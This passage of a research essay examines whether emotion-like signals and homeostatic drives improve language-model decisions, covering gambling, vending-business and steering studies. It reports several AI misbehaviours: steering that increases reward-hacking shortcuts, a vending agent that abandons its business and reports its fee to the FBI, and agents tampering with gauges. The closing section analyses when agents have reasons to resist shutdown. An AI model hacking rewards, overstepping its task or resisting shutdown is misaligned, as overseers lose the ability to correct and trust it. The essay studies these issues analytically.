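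A model that knows the right choice could still fail to act on it for several reasons unrelated to lacking a body. One is that it may carry out the steps incorrectly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats this gap between knowing and doing as a problem of keeping track of intermediate steps. A model can write a correct program and then fail to follow it, much as it can lose track of the pieces in a board game. The textbook's solution is to have an ordinary interpreter run the program.

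*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests another possibility, that a model may know it should choose at random with certain probabilities but be unable to do so. This inability could matter in games such as rock-paper-scissors, but it can't explain the gap in Gemma, because UCB selects a single arm and doesn't require randomness.

Training may also teach models to commit too early. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. If a wrong answer lost 1 point, guessing would score better on average only when the chance of being right was above 50 per cent. Kadambi complained that today's systems have no built-in costs, but a designer can add a penalty for wrong answers to the reward without giving the model a body.

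Finally, the task may be unfamiliar. Many psychology papers cover the Iowa game and card sorting, but probably few cover choosing among 20 coloured buttons. This could partly explain why Li and colleagues' models did so well and Gemma did not, although Gemma was also smaller and had more options to try.

### Chasing losses

Gamblers who lose often raise their bets to win the money back. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, tested six models for this behaviour, all small or older, such as GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each model started with $100 at a simulated slot machine that paid three times the bet on 30 per cent of spins. The average loss was 10 per cent of the amount bet, so a model with the odds available to it should have stopped at once.

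When every bet was $10, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1 per cent of games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rates ranged from 5 to 72 per cent. When they could choose their bets, the share of their remaining money that they bet rose by 58 per cent on average after a loss. With fixed bets it rose by only 10 per cent, and did so automatically, because $10 is a larger share of $90 than of $100.

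To find out which freedom did the damage, Lee, Shin and colleagues gave LLaMA one more at a time:

| What LLaMA could choose | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, every bet was $70 | 2% |
| One bet at the start, up to $70, then kept | 5% |
| A new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| A new bet each round, up to everything it had | 80% |

The damage came from the model being able to change its bet after a loss. The comparison with fixed bets is imperfect, because the model often stopped after its first loss or never bet at all when the bet was fixed, but the size of the betting limit clearly mattered much less.

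Encouraging the models to set themselves a goal also raised the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 per cent in a related investment game. With this instruction, the models raised their targets during play in nearly half of the games, compared with 11 to 17 per cent without it. Telling them to maximise reward had no such effect in that game.

Having a body doesn't protect people from chasing losses, so a model that chases losses needn't do so because it lacks bodily warnings. The researchers took their criteria for gambling problems from human gamblers, who have bodies and presumably feel their losses. In people, the distress of losing may even help drive the next bet.

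In every model that went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets freely, asking it to maximise expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies, while asking it to maximise its final balance had no such effect. The models may have learned loss-chasing from stories about gamblers. Lee, Shin and colleagues found little sign that models copied a worked example of a player who kept raising the bet, but this doesn't rule out that they learned the habit in training.

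### Keeping a quantity at its target

Gambling games reward an agent for getting more, but *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models on tasks where too much is as bad as too little, as with food or body temperature. The model had to hold a quantity near a target, and its reward, given as text, fell when it overshot. The paper reports systematic failures in which models behaved like runaway optimisers, pushing a quantity up without limit. The models succeeded for a while before failing, and their context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, was still far from full when they failed.

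A model can be told about a variable, a set point and a homeostatic reward and still regulate the variable badly, so describing a need to a model does not by itself give it that need. This doesn't refute the view that regulated internal variables are enough, because the models only read about the variable and had not learned to regulate it in training, whereas the simulated animals that balanced two nutrients had millions of steps of practice.

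### Running a business for months

Elliot's troubles showed mostly at work and in business, where one decision leads to the next. Simulated businesses resemble those settings more than slot machines do. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a single vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a daily fee of $2. They had to order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices, none of which is difficult on its own.

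The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. Many runs went wrong when, on the morning of the supplier's delivery date, the model assumed that the goods had already arrived, tried to stock the machine and got an error. In one run, Sonnet then declared the business closed instead of checking again later. When the daily fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime.

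Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that running out of memory alone caused the failures, although each model could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, or pieces of words. On average, Sonnet stopped making sales 51 days after its memory filled up, and across the models the two dates were only weakly related (a correlation of 0.17). GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Memory could still be part of the problem, since longer records may distract a model as well as inform it.

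The daily fee is a little like a metabolism, because the business fails if it can't pay. When the researchers removed the fee, GPT-4o mini didn't sell more, and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. They suggest it lacked the pressure of a recurring cost, an explanation that supporters of bodily stakes might welcome. But the test covered only one small model, with five runs per setting, and raising the fee to $5 just ended its runs sooner.

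Newer models seem to avoid the worst collapses. In October 2026, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, tested five current models on a network of 20 vending machines over 180 simulated days. Demand was unknown at the start, deliveries took about three days, and each visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting 40,000 yuan, but most did worse than a fairly simple set of stock-control rules:

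| | Average final assets, in yuan |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Stock-control rules | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

Kimi K3's results varied from run to run by about 46 per cent of its average, while those of GPT-6.1 Sol, GLM and Claude varied by about 11 per cent. Claude and GLM were consistent, but their results were not especially good.

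Some of the mistakes resemble those of a person who knows better. Claude's machines were empty about a quarter of the time, although suitable products were often in the warehouse. Kimi ordered 80 more units of a product when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse and had sold none for weeks. GLM tried to send out more of a product than it had, corrected itself, and made the same four impossible requests five days later. Shi and colleagues present such cases as illustrations and don't claim to know how common they are or what caused them.

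GLM seems to have failed to retain a lesson, since it understood the error well enough to fix it the first time. Kimi seems to have repeated an old order without checking each product. Small errors also add up over a long run. For example, an agent with a hypothetical 1 per cent chance of a serious mistake each day has only about a 16 per cent chance of getting through 180 days without one. Its ability to recover then matters more than how well it makes a typical decision.

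Lacking a body can't be why four models did worse than the stock-control rules, because the rules have no body either. The rules estimate demand from the last 30 days of sales, set a target for each product and restock towards it once a week. Supporters of internal variables may find this somewhat encouraging, since keeping stock near a target is a little like homeostasis. But the designers calculated the targets to balance lost sales against waste, and GPT-6.1 Sol did better than the rules without any such targets built in.

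### Comparing the models with the patients

The resemblance between these models and people with vmPFC damage is partial at best:

| | Patients with vmPFC damage | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa card game | Keep returning to the bad decks | Mostly choose the good ones |
| Past results | The latest one seems to count most | The whole record counts more than it does for people |
| Exploration | Try all the decks | Often settle on one option early |
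| Card sorting | Elliot did very well | Four of five models beat people |

Gemma calculated which arm was best and pulled another, much as the patients knew which decks were bad and still chose them. But the patients went back to decks that had already lost them money, while Gemma stayed with an arm that had given high rewards and left others untried. EVR seems to have had a third problem. He spent hours driving between restaurants and gathered plenty of information but couldn't settle on anything, whereas the models tend to settle too soon.

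The agents that stayed with the worse helper are more like the patients in Maia and McClelland's account, who found it hard to give up a good first impression. But the patients had seen deck B's penalties, while an agent that never tries the other helper can't learn that it is better. Researchers could test the comparison properly by giving models the Iowa game in both the original and the shuffled order. A model that failed the first and managed the second would share the patients' most distinctive pattern. Hiding the written list of past results would also help, because the model would then have to rely on whatever values it had formed.

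Even a close match wouldn't show that the two had the same cause. If an agent without a body fails, that doesn't show that the missing body caused the failure. All the language models in these studies lack a body, so the lack of one can't explain why GPT-6.1 Sol finished with more than three times the assets of Kimi K3, or why Gemma explored more after further training. Nor can it explain why the same LLaMA model rarely went broke with fixed bets but usually went broke when it could change them.

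A missing body might still contribute to a weakness that all the models share. Comparing them with people can't show whether it does, because people also have a different kind of memory, years of practice at ordinary errands and the ability to keep learning from their mistakes.

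## Whether adding internal signals to language models changes their choices

Researchers can compare a language model's choices with and without a signal added to its internal processing. This avoids the problem with comparing a model to a person, which is that the two differ in many other ways. Adding such a signal can change a model's choices a great deal, but no experiment described here shows that it improves those choices more than giving the model the same information as text.

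### How to find an emotion in a model

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. An emotion vector is a list of the same length that describes how activations typically differ when the text conveys a particular emotion.

If a model's activations consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, they might average (5, 1) over stories about fear and (3, 2) over stories about all emotions. The fear vector would be the difference, (2, −1). To steer the model towards fear, a researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. Adding half of the vector would turn (4, 4) into (5, 3.5).

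In 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found vectors for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the search on Gemma 2 27B, following these steps:

1. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, twelve for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it.
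2. Gemma read the stories. Hollowell averaged its activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion was usually clear.
3. For each emotion, he took the average over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. Every emotion had the same topics, so the topics should largely cancel out.
4. He removed the directions in which the activations varied most during emotionally neutral dialogues, since that variation had little to do with emotion.

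In both models, the vectors differed most between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Their positions on this scale correlated with people's ratings of the same emotions at 0.81 in Claude and 0.72 in Gemma. Hollowell used the base version of Gemma, which was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. A model can therefore learn representations arranged much like human feelings from text alone. Part of this arrangement comes from the words themselves, since the fixed numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before considering context gave a correlation of 0.48.

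### Strengthening desperation

Hollowell didn't steer Gemma, but he reports that Sofroniew and colleagues induced misaligned behaviour in Claude by steering it. According to Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, strengthening desperation increased Claude's tendency to earn reward through unintended shortcuts fourteenfold. Glover gives no starting rate, so the rise could be from 1 to 14 per cent or from 5 to 70.

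Claude's behaviour changed when the researchers changed the signal, so the representation affects what Claude does. This fits Patel's suggestion that a model might learn something like human valuations in pretraining. But the stronger signal made Claude's choices worse, at least as judged by whether the task was done properly.

The added desperation also didn't track anything that Claude needs. An animal's hunger falls when it eats, but the researchers set the strength of the desperation, and Claude could not lower it by choosing well. Without steering, the same vector may respond to something useful, such as signs in the text that a task is going badly. It would then carry information about the task rather than track a variable that the model has to regulate.

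### Random vectors change choices too

A change in behaviour after steering doesn't show that the emotion caused it, because any push to the activations may disturb a model. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 23 small models in seven games. In the ultimatum game, for example, one player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other player rejects the offer.

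When Llama 3.2 1B wrote out its reasoning, emotion vectors moved its choices by an average of 39 per cent of the possible range, while random vectors moved them by 40 per cent.

The emotion vectors and random vectors differed in the direction they moved choices. Research on people links anger with punishing others, for example, so an anger vector should make a model reject more offers. Lin and colleagues counted moves in the expected human direction as positive and moves the other way as negative. On this measure, the emotion vectors moved Llama's choices by 6 per cent of the range and the random ones by less than 1 per cent. Most of the effect was therefore disturbance, and a small part was human-like. Some other models, including Gemma 3, shifted their choices by about the average amount but with almost no overall movement in the human direction.

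Lin and colleagues also asked steered Qwen2.5 models to name their current emotion. Steering towards anger or happiness made that emotion the top answer in up to 29 of the 88 layers tested, but steering towards fear did so in at most 7, so it is doubtful that their fear vector reliably produced anything like fear. A model that chooses as people do may also still choose badly, since a player who angrily rejects a low offer gets nothing.

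### Fear and unsafe buildings

A clearer effect of emotion appears in Zhou (2026), in *FearCaut-Qwen*. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had to judge from photographs whether buildings were safe to use after an earthquake. It first described the damage and then applied safety rules to its description. Zhou took a fear vector from photographs that showed no damaged buildings and added it while the model judged 65 buildings:

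| | Unsafe buildings flagged, of 37 | Other buildings flagged, of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 10 | 0 |
| Fear added | 28 | 10 |
| Fear subtracted | 0 | 0 |
| Random vector added | 12 | 2 |

A vector for happiness had almost no effect. The direction of the push evidently mattered here, unlike in most of the games.

To find out whether the model had become better at recognising danger or only readier to report it, Zhou calculated two quantities:

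d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe buildings the model flags as unsafe, F is the share of other buildings it flags, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A higher d′ means the model separates the two groups better, and a higher c means it has a stricter threshold for flagging a building. With fear added, c fell from 1.35 to −0.16 and d′ fell from 1.52 to 1.03, so the model flagged more buildings without getting better at identifying the unsafe ones.

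This can still be an improvement if the model was previously too reluctant to call buildings unsafe. Without the vector, it missed 27 unsafe buildings. With the vector, it missed 9 and wrongly flagged 10. If both errors are equally bad, this is an improvement from 27 errors to 19. But if missing an unsafe building is more than twice as bad as a needless closure, declaring all 65 buildings unsafe without assessing any of them is better than using the steered model.

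Zhou did find an advantage over lowering the cut-off on the model's own probabilities, which gave a d′ of only 0.53 when it produced the same number of flags. These figures are rough, though, because they come from 65 buildings and one model.

Adding the vector only while the model described the photographs reproduced 94 per cent of the gain in flagged unsafe buildings. When Zhou kept the original descriptions and added fear only while the model applied the rules, the model flagged one more unsafe building. A somatic marker should change how the model weighs the same facts, but this vector mostly changed what the model reported as the facts. Adding and subtracting fear both raised the average severity of the damage described, but they moved the final decisions in opposite directions, so the vector did more than make the descriptions gloomier.

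### Bringing back an emotion with a memory

Glover came closer to Damasio's idea by storing an emotional signal from one event and adding it back in a similar situation. He used Gemma 3 1B, a very small model, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into separate, often interpretable features. When the model reads about an event, the program stores the features active in an early layer, which represent the scene, and the 50 most distinctive features in a late layer, which are supposed to represent the emotion. If a new scene resembles the old one in the early layer, the program adds the late-layer pattern back while the model writes. Glover calls this pattern the echo. Like the as-if body loop, the echo needs no bodily change.

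He compared four conditions: the echo alone, a text label describing what had happened, both, and neither. In the first test, the model had read about frightening events in an abandoned warehouse district and pleasant ones in a market. It then continued stories set in places that resembled the warehouse district to different degrees. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated how threatening each continuation was from 1 to 10, without being told which condition had produced it.

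For each step in similarity to the warehouse, the rating rose by 0.56 points with neither the label nor the echo, 0.80 with the echo alone, 1.20 with the label alone and 1.13 with both. The echo made the model's stories more sensitive to danger, but the plain-text label had a larger effect, and adding the echo to the label did not increase the effect further.

The second test required a choice between a blue path, where earlier travellers had come to harm, and a red path, where they had arrived safely. The model had a strong bias towards blue and towards whichever path the prompt mentioned first. Each condition had 40 valid choices:

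| | No echo | Echo |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 20% chose red | 22% chose red |
| Label | 52% chose red | 80% chose red |

Glover compares the model with only the label to Damasio's patients, who know what is dangerous but don't act on it. On this reading, the echo led the model to act on the label. The rise from 52 to 80 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 2.60).

The order of the paths suggests that the echo mainly helped the model overcome its bias towards the first option. When blue came first, the model chose red 10 per cent of the time with the label alone and 70 per cent with the label and the echo. Since half the choices had each order, the overall figures imply that when red came first, the model chose it about 95 per cent of the time with the label alone and about 90 per cent with both. So the model could act on the label without an echo when red came first, and the echo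 helped only when blue came first.

The echo may have carried the right feeling, or it may have weakened the bias enough for the label to take effect. Glover didn't test a random vector here, although random vectors changed the choices of other small models about as much as emotional ones did. The echo alone barely changed choices, which is evidence against disturbance being the whole explanation, but a disturbance could still have made the label more effective.

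Glover also set the echo four times as strong for the choices as for the stories, after trying a range of strengths and finding that only strong echoes changed the choices. At this strength, about half of the responses turned into unrelated stories.

The task also lacked much of what makes the Iowa game hard. The model had no payoffs to learn from over many rounds, and the label identified the dangerous path. The echo also didn't act quite like a somatic marker, because a marker attaches to one option, while the program added the same pattern at every token of the model's answer. Glover's formula selects the 50 features from all 16,384 in the late layer, not just from the 310 he had identified as emotional, so the echo may have carried some facts about the event as well as a feeling.

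### Confidence and budgets

An agent can also use signals about its own performance, such as how likely its answer is to be correct or how much of its budget is left. Unlike an added emotion, these signals can be right or wrong about the agent.

Models already contain some of this information. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), researchers predicted whether three open models would succeed at programming tasks, and did so more reliably from the models' activations than from the models' written output. The researchers did not feed this signal back to the agents.

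A model can act on its confidence without an added signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B tended to decline a question when its confidence fell below about 39 per cent. When instructions set a different threshold, the model adjusted but gave its own confidence too little weight. If the threshold rose by 10 percentage points, confidence had to rise by about 15 points for the model to stay as likely to answer.

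Putting the numbers into the prompt doesn't solve the problem. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models had to choose between answering alone and losing points to consult a helper. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the model is right 80 per cent of the time, the helper is right 90 per cent of the time, and asking loses 0.2 points. The model should answer alone, because that earns 0.8 points on average and asking earns 0.7. The models could compare stated numbers accurately, but when given the accuracy and penalty figures, they chose the higher-scoring action in only 58.5 to 69.0 per cent of trials, where chance would give 50. This is another knowing-doing gap, and missing information can't explain it, because the prompt contained everything the models needed.

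*BAGEN* (2026) found a similar problem with budgets. It asked five frontier models to keep estimating how much of a limited budget they would still need. The models were too optimistic and recognised late that a task was going to fail. Their estimates were still good enough for a simple rule to stop some hopeless runs early. Further training improved the estimates in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Apart from early stopping, the estimates didn't affect what the agents did.

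These results could lend some support to internal variables, since a model that has the right figures and still doesn't use them may need a signal that affects its choices directly. But a simple rule can also affect choices directly, as the stopping rule in *BAGEN* does.

Candia-Rivera proposes a higher standard for machine interoception. The machine has to track its own condition, keep it within bounds when something disturbs it, let its uncertainty change how it learns or decides, and adjust its subgoals when its condition worsens. A confidence estimate can meet the first requirement and part of the third. The added emotion vectors don't meet the first two, since the experimenter or a stored memory sets their strength and the agent has nothing to keep within bounds.

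### Separating information from regulation

Like the robot's battery gauge, any signal that tracks an agent's condition also informs the agent. An agent that spends less when such a signal rises may be regulating a need or just responding to a reminder that money is short. To tell which, a researcher would have to give the same model the same facts once as a signal and once as a plain reminder.

The agent could run a small simulated business with unknown demand and cash that can run out. The facts would be its cash level and how often its recent forecasts were wrong. In the text version, the prompt would state both at every step, so the agent never had to remember them. In the other version, these facts would set the strength of a vector added to the agent's activations. The vector would grow as cash fell below a set point or errors increased, persist from step to step, and shrink only when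 the agent's actions improved its cash level or forecasts.

| | Facts in the prompt | Added vector |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | No | None |
| Text | Yes | None |
| State | No | Follows the facts |
| Text and state | Yes | Follows the facts |
| Text and borrowed state | Yes | Follows the facts of another run |
| Text and random vector | Yes | Random direction, fixed strength |

The borrowed state would vary as much as the real one but carry no information about the agent's own business. The random vector would show how much the model's choices change from disturbance alone. Its strength has to stay fixed because if it varied with the cash level, the vector would carry the same information as the real state, and a model could learn to use that information.

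The model would also need training, since it wouldn't have learned what an added vector means. All six versions would get the same number of practice runs and the same reward for profit. The researcher would then repeat the experiment with an extra reward for bringing cash and errors back towards their set points, because otherwise the vector would only be an unusual way of delivering a message. The extra reward would give the text and state versions the same drive, so any remaining difference between them would come from the form of the signal.

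Before comparing choices, the researcher should check that the agent can report its cash level as accurately from the vector as from the text, because otherwise one version has better information.

The tasks should reward boldness as often as caution, because otherwise a vector that always made the agent cautious could appear to improve its judgement. Suppose an agent chooses correctly 60 per cent of the time in both kinds of task, and a fear vector changes this to 90 per cent where caution is right and 30 per cent where boldness is right. A test with only tasks that reward caution would show a gain of 30 percentage points, while a balanced test would show none. As in *STOCKTAKE*, the score could measure how close each agent's results come to those of a program that makes the best use of the same facts.

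If text alone did as well as text and state together, giving the agents the information in writing would be enough. If the borrowed state helped as much as the real one, the benefit would come from a general effect of adding a state, whether or not it was the agent's own. If the real state helped in both rounds, that would favour a direct signal over a written one, whether or not the agents had a drive. The strongest support for the view that regulated variables improve choice would come if the agents did better only after training to keep their cash and errors near the set points, including on choices that affected neither.

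The experiment requires access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for open models. It would also need far more choices than Glover collected. Chance can produce a gap of 20 percentage points with 40 choices per version, whereas a gap of 5 points would be hard to explain by chance with 1,000 independent choices per version.

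## Whether drives of its own would make an agent safer

Drives might make an agent safer even if they didn't improve its choices. An agent with needs can stop once they are met, and an agent that can be harmed may learn to care about harm to others. But an agent built to keep itself intact also has a reason to resist being switched off.

### Needs that can be satisfied

Discussions of AI risk often assume an agent that maximises some quantity without limit. In the standard example, an AI told to make paperclips keeps turning resources into paperclips, even resources people need for other things. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, points out that animals don't usually behave like this, because too much food or heat harms them just as too little does. An AI that treated "100 paperclips" as a need of this kind would stop at about 100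 and then stay idle if its other needs were met.

Pihlakas gives each objective a penalty equal to its weight times the square of its distance from the target. With a target of 100 paperclips and a weight of 1, going from 109 paperclips to 110 adds 19 points to the penalty, whereas a maximiser would count the extra paperclip as a gain. As with Keramati and Gutkin's drive, the agent gains most by attending to its most neglected need.

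### Making sure of the hundred

An agent with a limited goal won't necessarily limit what it does to reach that goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, the agent always gains more by making surer of the count than by stopping.

Suppose an agent gets 1 point if it has exactly 100 units and 0 otherwise. After counting once, it is 99 per cent sure that it has 100. If each recount removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the first raises its expected score by 0.009, the second by 0.0009 and the third by 0.00009. The gains never reach zero, so if recounting loses it no points, the agent never has a reason to stop. It may also have reason to get better scales or post a guard over the units.

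If each recount lowers the agent's score by 0.001 points, the agent recounts once and then stops. It stops because the effort is penalized, not because its target is 100. Pihlakas expects an agent's other needs to provide this penalty, because they go unmet while it counts. He also wants safety checks to have diminishing returns, since an AI with too strong a safety constraint might otherwise use all its resources to prove that it is safe.

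This works for an agent that can do only one thing at a time. But an agent that can write software could leave the counting to a copy of itself that has no other needs. The agent has little reason to restrain this copy unless the copy's side effects count against the agent's own objectives.

One could instead let the agent settle for a fixed expected result. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* gives the example of an agent whose target is an expected nine paperclips. It can stop once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. But the agent could also reach its target by turning itself into a maximiser, and the target does not rule this out.

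Animals mostly avoid endless checking because their drives depend on signals from the body. A rat that feels full stops eating without calculating the chance that it is wrong. A machine could also be satisfied once its gauge read 100, but it would gain as much from tampering with the gauge as from making the units. Metoyer's agents took a shortcut of this kind even though the relief they could get was strictly limited.

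Pihlakas acknowledges two further difficulties. If an agent can't reach one of its targets, that need stays furthest from being met and can take up all the agent's effort, so the agent has to be able to give up on it. Some needs also return every day, so they are limited at any one time but not over a lifetime. An agent that will be hungry tomorrow has a reason to secure tomorrow's food, and perhaps next year's.

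### Whether trained agents learn to stop

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2024) tested whether agents learn moderation, using eight main benchmarks in which an agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid. In one, the agent observes its own food level and loses points when the level is too low or too high. Others add water, coins that the agent must collect without neglecting food and water, or a second agent that needs the same food.

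Pihlakas trained three standard algorithms, each in three versions, for about a million steps per run and then tested them on new layouts. For comparison, he used an agent that acted at random, an agent with hand-written rules, and GPT-4o mini. These are some of the average scores:

| | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o mini | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect unlimited food | 0.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 | 19.9 |
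| Keep food in range | −90.8 | −90.7 | −92.8 | 8.2 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.8 | −182.1 | −185.5 | 16.1 |
| Share food with another agent | −87.5 | −81.8 | 11.4 | 41.5 |

The best trained agents collected unlimited food almost perfectly but regulated their food level no better than an agent acting at random. The hand-written rules show that the task was possible. Even when the layout stayed the same in training and testing, the best trained agent scored only −72.9 for keeping its food level in range.

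So an objective with a limit doesn't by itself produce an agent that respects the limit. The four-legged animals that balanced two nutrients show that training can succeed, but the safety argument depends on training succeeding reliably. Pihlakas also found that training produced agents that did well in 95 per cent of trials and failed badly in the other 5 per cent.

The scores are limited evidence of greed. They combine the penalties for eating too much and too little, so an agent with a low score may have starved. GPT-4o mini also had only one practice episode and one test episode in each world. *BioBlue* is better evidence of runaway behaviour in language models, because the models it tested pushed a quantity far past its target.

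In another world, food grew back more slowly the less of it was left. The agent with hand-written rules scored 0.6, and the random agent scored 9.0. The random agent took a while to find the food, so the food had time to spread across the map. The agent with hand-written rules had rules for keeping its own food level in range but none for letting the food supply recover. An agent can therefore limit its own consumption and still exhaust a resource that it and others depend on.

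### Feeding a partner

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that vulnerability could lead an agent to care about others. Other agents can open up or close off a vulnerable agent's future options, so protecting a partner's ability to act can protect its own. Because such an agent doesn't fully control even its own body, they think the line between itself and others may depend on how reliably it can coordinate with them. It may then come to treat a dependable partner as part of itself.

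Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested whether agents that regulate their own energy will help each other. They modelled their first world on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either high or low. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low unless it eats. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

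The Possessor's own drive is about 3.00 when its energy is low and 0.05 when it is high. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the Possessor:

- It regulates only its own energy.
- It also observes the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy.
- It doesn't observe the Partner's energy, but half of the Partner's drive is added to its own. They call this affective empathy.
- It has both the observation and the added drive.

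Each version was trained 20 times. In the two versions without the added drive, the Possessor rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short. In both versions with the drive, the two agents stayed alive for long periods. Without the observation, the Possessor passed food often, whether or not the Partner needed it. With the observation, it passed food mainly when the Partner needed it.

The arithmetic explains much of this. A Possessor with high energy that passes its food has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry, which raises its drive by 0.1 × 2.94 ≈ 0.29 on average. If it cares only about its own energy, nothing offsets that increase. If half of the Partner's drive is added to its own, feeding a hungry Partner brings relief of 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47.

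In two worlds where agents could move, again only those with the added drive learned to help. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to the Partner at the other end. In the other, both agents moved freely, but at each step there was a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that left an agent unable to move until its partner fed it.

### What the agents learned and what the designers built in

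The Possessor learned when to pass food and, in the larger worlds, how to deliver it. But Yoshida and Man put concern for the Partner into the Possessor's reward and chose its weight of 0.5. They say that helping needed some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) made one part of empathy learnable. The Possessor no longer had direct access to the Partner's energy level. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers, computed from its internal state by a fixed network that was the same for both agents. The Possessor learned to work out its own state from its own expression, then applied what it had learned to the Partner's expression.

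In the row of five squares, the two agents survived together for these average numbers of steps:

| | Trained to read expressions | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the Partner only | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Added drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The ranges cover giving the Possessor the Partner's expression either directly or after decoding. A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the agents that only observed it probably gave it almost no food. Learning to read expressions more than doubled survival for agents with both the observation and the added drive. For agents with only the added drive, the gain could be due to chance. Yoshida and Man didn't expect the added drive to help agents that couldn't read expressions, and they haven't fully explained why it did.

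This gives some support to the argument from care, because the Possessor used its own states to learn what another agent's expression meant. An agent without internal states would have had to learn this another way, for instance from labelled examples. But the method depended on the two agents expressing their states identically, so a robot could learn little about a tired person's face from how its own display changes when its battery is low.

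Neither study tested a Possessor that had no needs of its own and was driven only by the Partner's hunger. In the food-sharing world, such an agent would do best by feeding the Partner whenever the Partner was hungry, and it would have no conflict of interest. The experiments therefore don't show that an agent has to be vulnerable to help others. The Possessor's own hunger was a reason not to help. When both agents were hungry, eating the food gave the Possessor 2.94 points of immediate relief, while passing it to the Partner gave only 1.47.

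Christov-Moore and colleagues interpret the added drive as an extension of the agent's self and treat the result as support for their view. They also cite a simulation in which an agent that kept its future options open gave up some freedom of action so that a pet could move more, although its objective did not include helping. It did this when the program included the pet's states in the agent's representation of the world, and including them may have worked much like adding a drive.

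But Yoshida and Man's results don't refute their broader argument. The Partner's death ended the episode for the Possessor too, but this gave a well-fed Possessor no selfish reason to feed it, because by Keramati and Gutkin's identity, an agent with this kind of reward loses nothing if its episode ends while it is well fed. An agent trained to survive as long as possible might have fed its Partner, though perhaps only while its own survival depended on the Partner's.

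An added drive can also go wrong. In the 2025 version, the Possessor's relief depended on the expression it read on the Partner. If the Possessor could have changed that expression without feeding the Partner, it would have gotten the same relief. People sometimes do something similar when they look away from suffering instead of helping.

### Being switched off

Whether a homeostatic agent has a reason to resist shutdown depends on its reward and on whether its needs are met. Take the hungry agent from the earlier examples, with an energy of 4, a set point of 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and three meals within reach. The table shows how much more return it expects if it stays on than if someone switches it off now:

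| Reward | Needs already met | Hungry, with food in reach |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction of the drive | 0 | 34 |
| Running penalty for the drive | 0 | −2 |
| Reduction of the drive, minus 50 if switched off | 50 | 84 |

With a plain homeostatic reward, the agent has a reason to resist being switched off while it is hungry, but none once it is satisfied. With a running penalty for hunger, it does slightly better if it is switched off, because it avoids further hunger. Such a reward can make survival unattractive, and some agents in EVAAA learned to end an episode by dying. The can-collecting robot has no homeostatic drive, but it can always collect more cans, so it always has a reason to stay on.

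These figures favour homeostatic agents as long as shutdown doesn't count as harm. But the animal at dusk chose well only with an extra penalty for dying. Such a penalty would give even a satisfied agent a reason to resist shutdown if it treated shutdown as death. A designer could penalise breakdowns but not authorised shutdowns, though the agent would have to learn the difference.

Christov-Moore and colleagues' definition of a terminal state makes this distinction hard to draw. They count a state as terminal if the agent can't recover from it by its own efforts, even if someone else could repair it. A robot that is off can't turn itself back on, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if its owner plans to restart it.

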